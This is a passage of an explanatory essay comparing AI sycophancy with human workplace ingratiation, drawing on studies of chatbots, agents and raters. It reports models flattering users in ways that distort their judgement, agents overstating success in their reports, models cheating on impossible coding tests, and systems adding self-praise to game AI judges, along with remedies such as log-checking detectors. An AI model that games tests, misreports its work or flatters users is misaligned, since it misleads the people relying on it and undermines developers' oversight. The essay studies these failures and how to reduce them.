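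Users mind when they find out. In Yang, He and colleagues' cases, they expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages, compared with 18 percent in other conversations, and sorting out the problem took about four more messages and 13 minutes of the agent's time. It therefore matters a great deal when users give their approval. A rater who approves a report after only reading it may reward overstatement, while one who runs the program first will usually punish it.

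### What agreement does to the user

Flattery made some chief executives overrate their own judgement, and sycophantic models seem to have a similar effect on ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes taken from an online forum whose members had voted that the user was in the wrong. Because the researchers chose only disputes with that verdict, human agreement was zero by construction, so the 51 percent probably overstates the gap between a model and an individual person.

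They then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers, compared with the other replies.

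| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live conversation, participants' belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. The effect was smaller than in the imagined disputes, probably because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic model's responses were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view.

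Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on these ratings would therefore reinforce the answers that distorted participants' judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, thinks users know that models flatter them but don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Participants rated both kinds of reply as about equally objective, whereas Chan and Sengupta's students knew that the department store was flattering them and still warmed to it.

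The researchers randomly assigned the replies, so the evidence that the replies caused the effects is strong. The evidence about behavior is weaker, because they asked people right after a single conversation whether they intended to apologize, not whether they did. In the imagined disputes, they also compared a reply that sided with the participant to one that sided with the other person, so part of the difference may come from the second reply persuading people that they were wrong. Park and colleagues followed companies for years, but could not randomly assign the flattery.

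### Flattering a judge and gaming a scorer

A model can also get a high score without pleasing anyone. Developers often use automatic tests to score the programs a model writes, and the model can sometimes pass them by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. This is closer to the loan officers who re-entered an application with changed figures until the computer approved it than to the engineer's compliments, because flattery has no effect on automatic tests.

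Anthropic measures cheating with coding problems that have no honest solution. According to *Section 4a*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 percent. A low rate of flattery doesn't mean that a model will rarely cheat, and these figures don't show that a model will flatter. Reducing both would require fixing the tests and changing what human raters reward.

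Developers increasingly have one AI model grade another, since human raters are slow and expensive. Yang, He and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a program that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. In another project, SALMON, an assistant began adding statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, and continued until the developers added a rule against judging its own performance.

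These models promoted themselves but did not praise the judge, which resembles boasting more than ingratiation. People who boast tend to get slightly lower ratings from supervisors, but an AI judge that accepts confident statements without checking them will reward boasting. Some judges are harder to fool. In another team's tests, a fixed persuasive message that ignored the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons against a strong model, although more elaborate tricks worked better.

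### Where models and employees differ

Fear of losing their jobs and mistrust of their bosses explain much of why people stay silent at work, especially about bad news. An AI agent has no job to lose over a failed trial and no reason to mistrust a boss, so AI systems resemble people least in hiding bad news.

However, models' flattery is probably more effective because they have no careers. In the ingratiator's dilemma, a compliment was much more informative from someone with nothing to gain than from someone awaiting a rating. *Sycophantic Praise* cites research that users generally do not think AI systems have a strategic reason to praise them. They may therefore treat a chatbot's compliment as disinterested, although developers have trained the chatbot on people's approval. Du and colleagues add that these conversations are usually private. When the engineer flatters the director in a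 meeting, her colleagues can show their skepticism, but usually nobody else sees a chatbot tell a user that his business plan is brilliant.

Having many raters instead of one boss removes some kinds of pleasing and strengthens others. Suppose people prefer agreeable answers by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between individuals. An employee with one boss will learn that boss's tastes, which may include a dislike of agreement. With 1,000 raters, individual tastes nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.03 points in the average, so a model trained on their ratings learns the preference they share. Adding raters reduces flattery aimed at one boss, but it does not help when each of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users rates answers to their own questions.

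Stored memories of past conversations can make an AI system's situation more like that of an employee with a single boss. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Training also uses far more judgments than a person receives. An employee with one appraisal a year could never discover that his boss prefers agreement 51 times in 100. About 10,000 comparisons are enough to distinguish that preference from chance, and training can reinforce it whether or not any rater is aware of it. Models are therefore more likely than people to pick up faint preferences for flattery. Developers can reinforce candour in the same way, if they can get raters to reward it.

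Training stops, or at least pauses, when a model goes into use. A model that has learned to agree will keep agreeing with users even when they don't reward it. It is more like an employee who was promoted because they tend to agree than one who flatters deliberately to get ahead.

Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which no company can do with its engineers. Jain and colleagues used this activity to tell three kinds of agreement apart, and could still do so 97 percent of the time when only the situation, and no instruction, had prompted the agreement. So far this helps only with detection, since finding a behaviour inside a model does not mean that one can remove it.

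### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word

These differences give some support to Batzner and colleagues' objection that the word implies a motive. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers.

The Social Sycophancy Scale has since filled that gap. Its designers first included questions about whether the chatbot seemed sincere and natural, but dropped them because the answers were not consistent with the rest. They kept a question about whether it "prioritized getting in A's good graces", where A was the user. So people can recognize a chatbot as eager to please without deciding whether it is sincere, whereas a human flatterer's success depends mostly on seeming sincere.

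The word "ingratiation" does little harm as a description of a model's behaviour, but it misleads people who use it to predict what the model will do next. An employee who flatters in order to be promoted may also hide his mistakes, court the next boss and stop when the incentive disappears. A model that agrees too much may do none of these things, and one that cheats on automatic tests may not flatter at all.

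### What has reduced it in models

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. On the impossible coding problems, such an instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5 to 20 percent, but Opus 4.6's only from 45 to 37.5 percent. On tasks that involved operating ordinary computer programs, the rates with such an instruction were 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 31.6 percent for Opus 4.6. An instruction works only if the model can tell that it is cheating, and *Confident and Wrong* found that simple prompting did little for agents that had misunderstood the problem.

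Changing the tone of sycophantic answers does not protect users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these answers had much the same effect on people whether the style was warm or neutral. The effect was also much the same whether participants were told that the answer came from a person or an AI system, so labeling answers as AI-written may not help either.

Intervening inside the model has had mixed results. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* showed that praise and agreement with wrong claims can be adjusted separately, so reducing one may not reduce the other. But the models in its main tests started with almost no wrong agreement, so the evidence comes mostly from increasing it. Jain and colleagues could produce strategic ingratiation almost completely in a neutral model by adding a few directions to its activity. Removing such directions from a model that was already agreeing changed its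 behaviour by less than 7 percent, apparently because the model stores the tendency in several places.

Retraining seems to have done more, at least for honest reporting. Dishonest summaries fell from 65.2 to 4.6 percent, the largest improvement in any of these measurements. But the two figures come from different models, and when a developer changes many things between models, it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. The developer also tested its own products.

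Checking an agent's report against the log of its actions is the remedy with the best independent evidence. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which does this by looking for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. On 419 reports it scored 93 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 80 percent for the same underlying model when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The conversations used to develop and test the detector came from the same collection, so it may do less well on other kinds of work.

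This resembles the Argentine bank, where ratings improved because loan officers were more candid when a successor was about to see the same companies. An agent's log is more complete than anything the engineer's successor would inherit. It would also let a developer reward accurate reports directly, though a model trained against the detector might learn to write claims the detector misses.

Agreement and praise usually leave no such log to check. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI therefore promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgement, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if the users who tried it liked it.
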